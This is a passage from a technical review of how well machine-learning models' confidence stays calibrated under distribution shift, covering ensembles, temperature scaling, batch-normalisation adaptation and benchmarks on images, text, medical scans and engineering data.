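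BatchEnsemble can fail in a similar way. In the comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues, its ECE on CIFAR-10 at severity 5 was 0.308, within the margin of error of the single network's 0.323 and far above the deep ensemble's. Its mutual information at that severity was only 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. It also detected unknown images no better than the single network, with an AUROC on house numbers of 0.888 against 0.893.

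In a small network trained on MNIST digits, BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and hardly ever gave different answers, even on unfamiliar images. The sets of weights BatchEnsemble can reach are also provably a vanishingly small part of those available to independent networks. The measurements are better evidence that the members behave alike, because even a very restricted set of weights can contain classifiers that behave differently.

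This finding may not hold for larger networks. Zamyatin and colleagues trained their networks for 75 passes through the data, while the original BatchEnsemble experiments used wider and deeper networks and at least 250 passes. Havasi and colleagues, who also used a larger network and 250 passes, found that BatchEnsemble reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 by 16%, compared with 5% in Zamyatin and colleagues' study. BatchEnsemble's members still made noticeably more similar predictions than independent networks did, and a deep ensemble reduced ECE by 43%.

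Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting entropy and mutual information alongside accuracy and calibration. The evaluator can compute both from predictions already collected. If mutual information stays near zero on heavily corrupted images, the members are giving nearly the same predictions, and any improvement over a single network probably comes from something other than averaging.

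## Whether more accurate models are better calibrated under shift

Most of the comparisons so far keep the same network and change the method that produces its probabilities. Someone who downloads a pretrained classifier instead chooses between networks of different designs and sizes, with no such method added. Among the image classifiers available in 2021, the most accurate were, for the most part, also the best calibrated on corrupted inputs, but this pattern is less reliable for newer image classifiers and for language models.

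### Comparing methods and comparing networks

Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on one network and found that good calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to shifted data. This is compatible with the results of Minderer and colleagues, who compared different networks and found that the ones best calibrated on clean data were also the best calibrated on several shifted datasets.

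Call a model's average confidence minus its accuracy its gap. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which adds a drift $d$ to the gap:

$$g_{\text{shifted}} = g_{\text{clean}} + d$$

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every level, its ECE is the absolute value of its gap, meaning its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose three methods on one network have gaps of +0.04, 0 and −0.05 on clean images, and a corruption adds 0.12 to each. Their ECEs are 0.04, 0 and 0.05 on clean images, but 0.16, 0.12 and 0.07 on corrupted ones. The third method goes from the highest ECE to the lowest because it started out underconfident.

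Suppose three networks all have calibration gaps near zero on clean images, but the same corruption adds 0.04 to one network's gap, 0.10 to another's and 0.20 to the third's. Their calibration ranking on corrupted images then depends almost entirely on these increases. Calibration on clean images predicts that ranking only if the networks with the smallest clean-image gaps also have the smallest increases, which was mostly true in Minderer and colleagues' collection.

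Real methods and networks differ in the clean gap and the drift. Ensembles, for example, lower both the drift and the starting confidence. But temperature scaling and similar corrections mainly change the clean gap, so their ranking on clean data does little to predict their ranking under heavy corruption.

### The 2021 study of 180 image classifiers

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks were poorly calibrated and that larger ones were worse. To see whether this still held, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. They plotted ECE against classification error on ImageNet and its shifted versions, before and after fitting a temperature on 10,000 clean images.

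The best families were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which, unlike ResNet, are not convolutional networks. Both were accurate and well calibrated on clean images. As corruption increased, their calibration worsened more slowly than that of the other families, with or without temperature scaling.

Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images. The larger of two ViT models had a higher ECE than the smaller (0.017 against 0.010) but misclassified fewer images (11.8% against 19.4%). Under heavy corruption, the larger models had the lower ECE in most families, especially after temperature scaling.

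At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, a family of ResNets, and neither enlarging a BiT model nor pretraining it on more data closed the gap. One BiT model had a temperature-scaled ECE of 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 after 12.8 million and 0.0185 after 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the network's design was responsible, but they did not isolate which part.

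Their evidence that clean results predict shifted ones is partly about accuracy. They found that if no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet, the same was generally true on the shifted datasets. Accuracy rankings tend to be more stable than calibration rankings, so this is a weaker claim than saying ECE on clean images predicts ECE on corrupted ones.

Other comparisons between networks have not found the same stability. These include the satellite-image tests by Lehmann and colleagues and the single networks that Abe and colleagues collected. Minderer and colleagues' collection ran from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to the best models of 2021, and a correlation is easier to find across such a wide range. Clean ECE is a weak guide for choosing among a few similar networks.

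### Why accuracy and calibration tend to improve together

Some correlation between accuracy and calibration follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.05 on average, because its confidence can't exceed 1, while a model that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 0.40.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared this ceiling with results from more than 650 tests of language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In set-ups where the models were mostly overconfident, the researchers saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what the ceiling imposes.

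A similar effect appears when models don't adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the task. If a model always has confidence $q$ and its accuracy $a$ is lower, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

so every extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a point, even though the confidence is no more informative than before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared pairs of language models on five question-answering datasets. The more accurate model of a pair tended to have the lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

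There is also a less mechanical reason. Minderer and colleagues point out that random noise in a model's scores raises both kinds of error, since it makes the model pick the wrong class more often and makes its confidence less meaningful. For some families they could describe the relation across models and datasets with a simple curve,

$$\text{ECE} = a \times (\text{classification error})^k$$

but the constants $a$ and $k$ differed between families. Two networks with the same accuracy could therefore have quite different ECEs.

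Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained one large BiT model for longer, its classification error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% but its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

To compare models fairly, Yang and colleagues adjust for accuracy. One adjustment gives the more accurate model's mistakes extra weight until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. Suppose two models always have confidence 0.9, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30. Weighting the first model's right answers by 0.75 and its wrong ones by 2 lowers its accuracy to 60% and raises its ECE to 0.30, the same as the second model's.

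Yang and colleagues applied this and two other adjustments to small and large versions of the same language models. The adjustment reversed which model looked better calibrated in 0 to 53% of cases, depending on the setting. So part of the large models' apparent advantage in calibration came from getting more answers right.

Adjusted scores are useful for studying how models assign confidence to right and wrong answers, but most users have a broader question. A model that is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but the same weights would give it an ECE of 0.20. Someone deciding whether to trust a stated confidence of 0.8 needs the unadjusted score, along with the model's accuracy.

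Minderer and colleagues compared the cost of using a more accurate model with that of using a better calibrated one when the user can refer some cases to a person for a fixed fee. In one comparison, a ResNeXt model had 3 points lower classification error and a ViT model had 3 points lower ECE. The ResNeXt model had the lower cost in most realistic settings.

This result favours accuracy partly because the test refers a fixed share of cases, so only their ranking matters. Calibration would matter more in a clinic that accepts every prediction above a set confidence.

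### Newer image classifiers that start out underconfident

By 2025 the usual pattern no longer held for some leading image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). They tested all six on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it, and the natural shifts ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

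On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but had higher expected calibration error (ECE), because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. As corruption increased, the older networks' ECE rose as expected, but the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNetV2, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on clean images for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

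The signs of the gaps explain this. In the invented example below, each network is either overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout, so its ECE is the size of its gap. The example simplifies recalibration to shifting every confidence by the amount that removes the gap on clean images, whereas real temperature scaling changes some predictions more than others.

| | Clean | Mild shift | Severe shift |
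|---|---|---|---|
| Older network: accuracy | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| Older network: confidence | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Older network: gap | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Older network: gap after recalibration | 0 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Newer network: accuracy | 86% | 78% | 55% |
| Newer network: confidence | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Newer network: gap | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Newer network: gap after recalibration | 0 | +0.02 | +0.11 |

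Under severe shift, both networks move towards overconfidence by almost the same amount. The older network's ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.15, while the newer network's falls from 0.09 to 0.02 because it starts out underconfident. Recalibration removes this underconfidence, which helps the newer network on clean and mildly shifted images but raises its ECE under severe shift from 0.02 to 0.11.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner's recalibration results follow this pattern. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's clean ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5, and the more elaborate recalibration methods also worsened calibration at those levels. Recalibrating ConvNeXt improved its calibration considerably on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, where the shift is much larger. Recalibration helped ResNet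 and ViT, which started out overconfident, on both datasets.

After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift, so the older networks aren't a better choice under shift. The drift also differs more between real networks than in the example. It was smaller for the newer networks, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely shifted images.

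These results conflict less with the 2021 study than they first appear to. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT, and although it was worse calibrated before temperature scaling, it was better calibrated afterwards. Minderer and colleagues had recommended looking at scaled results because a simple bias in confidence can hide other differences between networks.

Training techniques are a likely source of the underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of one network with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had mostly lowered the network's confidence before scaling was applied. Mixup has a similar effect. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* does not separate the effects of training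 techniques, pretraining data and network design.

The newer networks also stopped behaving unusually when Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner adapted them to medical images. On skin photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, ECE rose along with classification error for every network they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. On all four of their medical datasets, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers. These results make it unlikely that a network's design alone determines how its calibration responds to shift.

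### Plex and large pretrained models

Several contributors to Uncertainty Baselines, including Dustin Tran and Zachary Nado, later tested whether one large pretrained model could do well on many reliability tasks. In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) used 10 types of task and 40 datasets, and released the code as part of the Uncertainty Baselines library. They built a vision model on ViT and a text model on T5, Google's pretrained language model, and added BatchEnsemble and a modified last layer to each.

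The vision evaluation averaged ECE over three clean datasets and six others, four of them shifted versions of ImageNet. The average fell as the models grew from 22 million to 325 million parameters. It was also lower after pretraining on JFT, Google's private collection of web images, than on the smaller ImageNet-21K. The 2021 study found no such benefit from more data, but it tested this on clean images with temperature-scaled ResNets, so both results can hold.

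The additions roughly halved the average ECE on clean data compared with the plain pretrained model. On text, the medium-sized model with the additions was on average better calibrated than the large model without them.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether a model's loss on held-out pretraining data predicted its later scores. It predicted most of them, including accuracy and the detection of unknown classes, where the correlation was 0.99, but it did not predict calibration. Better pretraining should therefore improve accuracy, but it may not make the model's probabilities better calibrated.

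On the shifted Indian eye scans in Band and colleagues' benchmark, Plex was only slightly more accurate than the best earlier ensemble (88.8% against 87.6%), but its probabilities were much better, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.45 against 0.92. On the unshifted American scans, the ensemble did better on both measures.

Text shifts gave less consistent results. HANS, for example, is a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue to whether one sentence follows from the other. Larger models were more accurate on HANS and similar tests, but size had no consistent effect on calibration.

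### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Researchers rarely test language models on the same questions at five levels of corruption, as ImageNet-C does with images for image classifiers. More often, they train or calibrate a model on one dataset and test it on another. The new questions may then be harder as well as unfamiliar, and researchers need a control to separate the two effects.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report most of the numbers needed for such a control. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on ARC-Easy, a dataset of easy school science questions, and tested it on three other multiple-choice datasets. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on two of those three datasets.

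| Test set | Accuracy after ARC-Easy | ECE after ARC-Easy | ECE after fine-tuning on the test set's own training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.172 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | Not tested |

ECE almost tripled between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. A model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself did almost as badly, so most of the increase came from harder questions rather than shift. The model's confidence barely changed on the harder questions. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which is between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four datasets.

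Xie and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method keeps the model's predictions close to those from that early stage. On CommonsenseQA, it cut ECE from 0.254 to 0.125 and raised accuracy by only one point.

The confidence that models state in words can be just as unresponsive to changes in accuracy. According to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size, and larger models had lower ECE only because their accuracy rose towards that level. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are designed to be tempting. A temperature fitted on ARC would have barely reduced the overconfidence on TruthfulQA.

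*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Gemma4-8B when it answers without reasoning first. Its calibration error was 0.003 on medical triage and 0.286 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. With only 300 examples per dataset, the triage result is too imprecise to prove good calibration, but the e-SNLI error is far too large to be noise.

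A few studies corrupt the same inputs by controlled amounts. *Know What You do not Know* tested GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus on questions with increasingly corrupted images. Accuracy declined slightly while stated confidence stayed about the same, so ECE rose. At high severities the models sometimes refused to answer, and the scores exclude those questions, which makes the results harder to interpret.

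Misspelling is the equivalent shift for text. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in its answer in several passes instead of writing from left to right, on school maths problems. With human typos that left the numbers intact, LLaDA solved 76.5% of the problems, and the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.666 on clean text to 0.633. Swapping characters at random, which could also garble the numbers, reduced accuracy to 37% and that chance to 0.575, not much better than guessing.

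*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that choose among fixed options. Random typos and similar noise lowered the accuracy of one model, Jev, by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 points. For another model, Laya, the researchers searched for the most damaging typos. A few were enough to change confident decisions, and Laya's confidence did not indicate that those decisions were vulnerable.

Post-training can affect a language model's calibration more than its size does. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained and answered without step-by-step reasoning generally had low calibration error, even with fewer than a billion parameters, and the error was unrelated to accuracy.

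Training after pretraining often made models' confidence less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the pretrained version of a Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. They attribute the difference to preference training, which, unlike the other two kinds, doesn't use a proper scoring rule. They tested the models on ordinary question sets rather than graded shifts, so their results don't show how quickly each version's calibration would decline as the shift increased.

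The 2019 warning about comparing methods on clean data also applies to language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes fitting calibration methods on one group of languages and testing them on another, such as Romance and non-Romance. The best method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. A variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the best method under every type of shift, and worse than the raw probabilities when the shift was between maths datasets.

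Temperature scaling has the same weakness. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it gave the lowest ECE for most of the four language models tested when the test questions matched the data used to fit it. On questions from other domains, it raised LLaMA's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251.

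## Recalibrating a model for shifts met in practice

A model's confidence usually needs more correction as the shift grows, but a temperature fitted on clean data stays the same. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Each assumes something about the new inputs, and much of the evidence comes from artificially corrupted images, so tests on real shifts are especially important.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data falls short

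With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. A confidence of $c$ corresponds to a difference of $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which temperature scaling divides by $T$. To bring a confidence of $c$ to an accuracy of $a$, the temperature has to be

$$T = \frac{\ln\frac{c}{1-c}}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

Suppose a model is right on 90% of clean images and always has confidence 0.95. Its two logits differ by 2.94, and a confidence of 0.90 needs a difference of 2.20, so dividing the logits by a temperature of about 1.34 calibrates the model. A new camera then lowers accuracy to 70% but raw confidence only to 0.93. The same temperature lowers that confidence to about 0.87, which is still 0.17 too high. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of about 3.05.

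Using 3.05 everywhere isn't a solution, because it would lower confidence on clean images to 0.72. The temperature depends on which images the evaluator fits it on:

| Calibration images | Temperature | Confidence, clean images (90% right) | Confidence, shifted images (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Clean | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Clean, plus a tenth as many unrelated images | 1.55 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
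| Half clean, half shifted | 1.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Shifted | 3.05 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The third row assumes that the model gives the unrelated images a raw confidence of 0.93 and that their labels favour neither class.

No single temperature calibrates the model in both columns. Raw confidence falls by only 0.02 while accuracy falls by 20 points, so the shift is barely detectable from confidence alone. The evaluator can either accept a compromise temperature or look for signs of the shift outside the logits.

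### Fitting on perturbed or unrelated images

One remedy is to calibrate the model on artificially shifted images. In their 2020 paper, Tomani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in equal steps from its level on clean images to chance. They then fitted the temperature, or another correction, on all ten sets together. This assumes that random noise represents later shifts reasonably well.

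They tested the result on rotated, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images and on the standard ImageNet corruptions. Fitting the temperature on noisy images lowered the average ECE for 9 of 11 networks, in one case from 0.158 to 0.053. For VGG19, an ImageNet network, it raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.093. The CIFAR-10 test changes were all geometric, so similarity to the noise used for fitting can't explain the gains there. The ImageNet tests, however, included shot and speckle noise, which look much like that noise.

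On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted this way left networks about as badly calibrated as no correction did. Isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a rising step function, did better. Fitting it on noisy images instead of clean ones lowered average ECE for all 11 networks and did little harm on clean data. But its average NLL was higher than with ordinary temperature scaling for 10 of the 11, for example 2.93 against 2.65 for an ImageNet ResNet-50.

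An evaluator who has labelled data from several sources can use that data instead of noise. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes correcting the model's confidence on each new input with the settings of the nearest group of calibration data. This works only if the new conditions resemble at least one of the old sources.

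Another option is to mix in a few images that have nothing to do with the task. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use them to set a separate temperature for each image. They start from the energy of the logits, $E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and calculate

$$T(x) = T_{\text{clean}} - \theta_1 P_1(E) + \theta_2 P_2(E)$$

Here $P_1$ measures how typical the energy is of correctly classified images, and $P_2$ measures how typical it is of misclassified and unrelated images. The constants $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ come from fitting.

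Roschewitz and colleagues tried a simpler version with ordinary temperature scaling. They label each unrelated image with equal probabilities for all classes, so fitting penalises confident answers on those images and raises the temperature. In the two-class example, this reduces overconfidence on shifted images from 0.17 to 0.14 and makes the model underconfident by 0.03 on clean ones. The temperature is fitted without information about the coming shift and lowers the model's confidence on all images, which helps if the shift would otherwise leave it overconfident.

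### Adjusting for distance from the training data

A more selective approach is to lower confidence only on inputs that look unfamiliar. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replace the fixed temperature with one that depends on the image:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

For each chosen layer $l$, $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the layer's representation of the image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the representations of the training images, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The weights $w_l$ must be positive, so a greater distance always raises the temperature.

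The method learns its weights from clean validation images alone. It uses the more unusual of these images to learn how much confidence should fall with distance, and assumes that the pattern continues further out.

The researchers combined this adjustment with five existing corrections on 12 networks. ECE, averaged over clean images and all five corruption severities, fell in 59 of the 60 combinations. The gain varied widely. With temperature scaling, ECE fell from 0.072 to 0.044 for a BiT network but only from 0.0881 to 0.0879 for Xception. For a Vision Transformer, temperature scaling alone had raised the average from 0.038 to 0.042, and the distance adjustment brought it back to 0.038.

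The fitted weights were large for a few intermediate layers and never for the logits. This suggests that the earlier layers contain useful signs of shift that corrections based only on the logits do not use. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that locate objects in 3D, and reports that its measure of familiarity drifts steadily as the shift grows.

The gains were less reliable on real shifts. When Roschewitz and colleagues added the distance adjustment to several corrections, it helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners but worsened some corrections on tissue slides from new hospitals. It made little difference on three other tasks.

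### Recomputing batch statistics at prediction time

The remedies so far change the model's probabilities after the network has finished. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, change the signals inside it. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each signal $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

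where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normally, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are stored during training and never change afterwards. In prediction-time batch normalisation, the program recalculates both from the batch of test images it is about to classify. It needs no labels and no retraining.

Suppose a signal had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog shifts the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.5. Under the stored statistics, a foggy image with a value of 2.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that later layers rarely received in training. If the batch's own statistics are used instead, the same value is one standard deviation above the mean, which is within the usual range. Nado and colleagues found that corruption pushes internal signals outside their training range, and that recalculating the statistics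 largely brings them back.

The method improved accuracy and calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and slowed the decline on the Criteo advertising data. It also combined well with ensembles. Batches of about 100 images gave most of the benefit. Reusing the statistics from a single batch of each corruption for all later batches worked almost as well. Recalculating the statistics for only the last normalisation layer did worse than recalculating none.

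But the method backfired on a network trained with the help of 300 million web images. On corrupted ImageNet, this network did better with its stored statistics, perhaps because its training images already included many similar kinds of damage. The results were also mixed on ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild:

| Model and statistics | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, stored | 62.0% | 0.514 | 0.085 |
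| One network, recalculated | 58.3% | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble of ten, stored | 65.5% | 0.464 | **0.020** |
| Ensemble of ten, recalculated | 62.1% | 0.502 | 0.026 |

Both models lost more than 3 points of accuracy. The single network's ECE improved but its Brier score got worse, and the ensemble got worse on every score. The stored statistics still suited these images, so replacing them with noisier estimates from a small batch made the predictions worse overall.

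On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, recalculation lowered a DenseNet's ECE from 0.407 to 0.290. The network classified fewer than 2% of these images correctly with or without recalculation, so ECE fell almost entirely because the network became less confident.

The method also assumes that each batch is a random sample of the new conditions. If a wildlife camera sends 100 pictures of the same herd of deer, subtracting that batch's mean could remove part of the signal that identifies a deer. Since the model adapts to the test inputs, its results belong in a separate table from those of frozen models.

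### Eight tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared many of these remedies on eight image tasks:

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 | Photographs in 17 and 30 broad classes | Different subgroups of the same classes |
| iCam | Camera-trap photographs, 182 classes | New locations |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Two other hospitals with different staining |
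| CXR | Chest X-rays from one collection | X-rays from another collection |
| RETINA | American eye scans, five grades of disease | French and Indian scans |
| EMBED | Mammograms from one type of scanner | Other scanners and image types |
| DomainNet | Photographs, 345 classes | Clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches |

Of the 420 models trained, 240 started from random weights and covered six network designs. The other 180 began as foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data.

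The researchers trained each network in five ways. The control used ordinary cross-entropy, which is the same as minimising NLL. The second method was label smoothing at 5%. Entropy regularisation rewarded less concentrated predictions, and focal loss gave less weight to examples the model already classified confidently. The last method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. The researchers chose the strength of each technique using only calibration on clean data, because nobody can tune a model on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

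Without recalibration, the combined method was the best calibrated under shift. Among models trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither component worked as consistently alone. After recalibration, however, no training method was consistently better than plain cross-entropy, so special training seems worthwhile mainly if the model won't be recalibrated.

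When recalibrating single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. These images were photographs of textures, even for X-ray models. Ordinary temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as Kim and Kwon's more elaborate method, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant when all of them used the same images. The best number of unrelated images varied by task, but about 10% of the size of the clean calibration set was usually a good compromise.

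Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both clean and shifted data and with every correction. The gain was clearest in the Brier score, partly because these models were also more accurate. To check whether size explained the advantage, the researchers compared two networks of the same design, one trained from scratch and one pretrained. The pretrained network was better calibrated, so the advantage came from pretraining. Recalibration still helped the foundation models considerably.

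### Recalibrating before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random groups of three trained models. Ensembling improved calibration with every correction they used, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results in the study.

Fitting a temperature for each ensemble member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than fitting one temperature after averaging. On clean data, fitting one temperature afterwards gave lower ECE on five of the eight tasks. This is consistent with Wu and Gales's argument that an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident if it is more accurate than they are. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence, which otherwise offsets some of the overconfidence that comes with shift.

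Adding unrelated images to the members' calibration sets often harmed the ensembles, probably because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough. It worsened ECE under shift on the eye scans, mammograms and tissue slides, and did even more damage on clean data. The best method for an ensemble is therefore to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member on clean data, then average. These ensembles could mix different network designs, unlike those in the 2019 study, so their members may have disagreed more.

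Better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on clean data. For single models, the researchers saw this trade-off on five tasks: Living17, Entity30, the eye scans, the tissue slides and the X-rays. A hospital that expects most of its scans to resemble the training data might reasonably prefer the ordinary temperature.

### Eye scans and referral to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy detection is a useful test outside the standard image benchmarks because the uncertainty estimate has a clear purpose in choosing which scans a doctor should review. Filos and colleagues (2019) set up an early version of this test in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, with American scans for training and Indian scans for testing.

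*Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) extended the comparison to scans from the United States, Finland, India and France. Referral often did not help. On the American scans, referral based on uncertainty did not improve the performance of an ordinary network, a deep ensemble or an ensemble of radial Bayesian networks. On the Indian scans, an ensemble of variational networks reached the highest AUC, 96.1%, without referring any cases. The paper's results on the Indian scans also differed from those of Filos and colleagues, so conclusions about a method may not hold with a different network or set-up, even on the same images.

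In the severity test by Band and colleagues, all 3,524 shifted scans show severe or worse disease. A model that called every eye diseased would therefore get all of them right, however confident it was. Scores on these scans mean little without the scores on the 40,727 milder ones.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial cloud to the test images. At severity 3, temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Before scaling, both groups had an ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so the temperatures had little miscalibration to correct there, and they also helped little under cloud.

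Ensembles helped only in part. Each had five members that used the same frozen network and differed only in the final classifier. For one network, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These ensembles couldn't correct errors in the image features their members shared, so these results are weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

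On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to almost nothing as cloud thickened, because many wrong answers had confidence as high as the right ones. Average accuracy was 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. The heaviest setting covers the whole image in cloud, so no method could be expected to recover much accuracy there, but a trustworthy model would have assigned low confidence to its answers.

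The researchers suggest looking for shift in the network's internal representations instead of its confidence. Satellite-pretrained networks were more overconfident than the others, but their representations changed less under corruption, so shift may be hardest to detect in the networks that most need correcting. The researchers did not test a correction based on how far the representations move. One satellite-pretrained network, Panopticon, was an exception because it had stable representations but made few confident mistakes.

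### Engineering predictions under graded shift

The same approach works for predicting quantities. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

They tested the methods under three conditions. In the first, test examples came from the same conditions as the training data. In the second, the conditions overlapped but the test set had more examples from one end. In the third, the conditions were new, such as concrete older than any in the training set, a power plant in hotter weather or an engine with an unfamiliar fault. The share of true values inside the predicted range, averaged over the seven datasets, was:

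| Method | Same conditions | Overlapping conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Variational inference | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | **0.75** |

The two conformal methods are the closest equivalent to recalibration on clean data. They adjust the width of each range using errors on held-out examples from the original conditions. This guarantees that the ranges contain the true value 95% of the time on average, but only when new examples come from the same source.

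The main finding of 2019, that uncertainty estimates get worse with shift, clearly holds here. But ensembles no longer have an advantage, and did worse than dropout on average under new conditions. A statistical test showed no consistent ranking among the 11 methods that always give an answer, though with only seven datasets it could easily miss a moderate difference.

On a ship-engine dataset, a Gaussian process with default settings predicted ranges that contained every true value but were useless, because they were twice as wide as the full spread of the data. The deep ensemble's ranges were too narrow, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger, so labelled data from the new conditions might be enough to rescale them.

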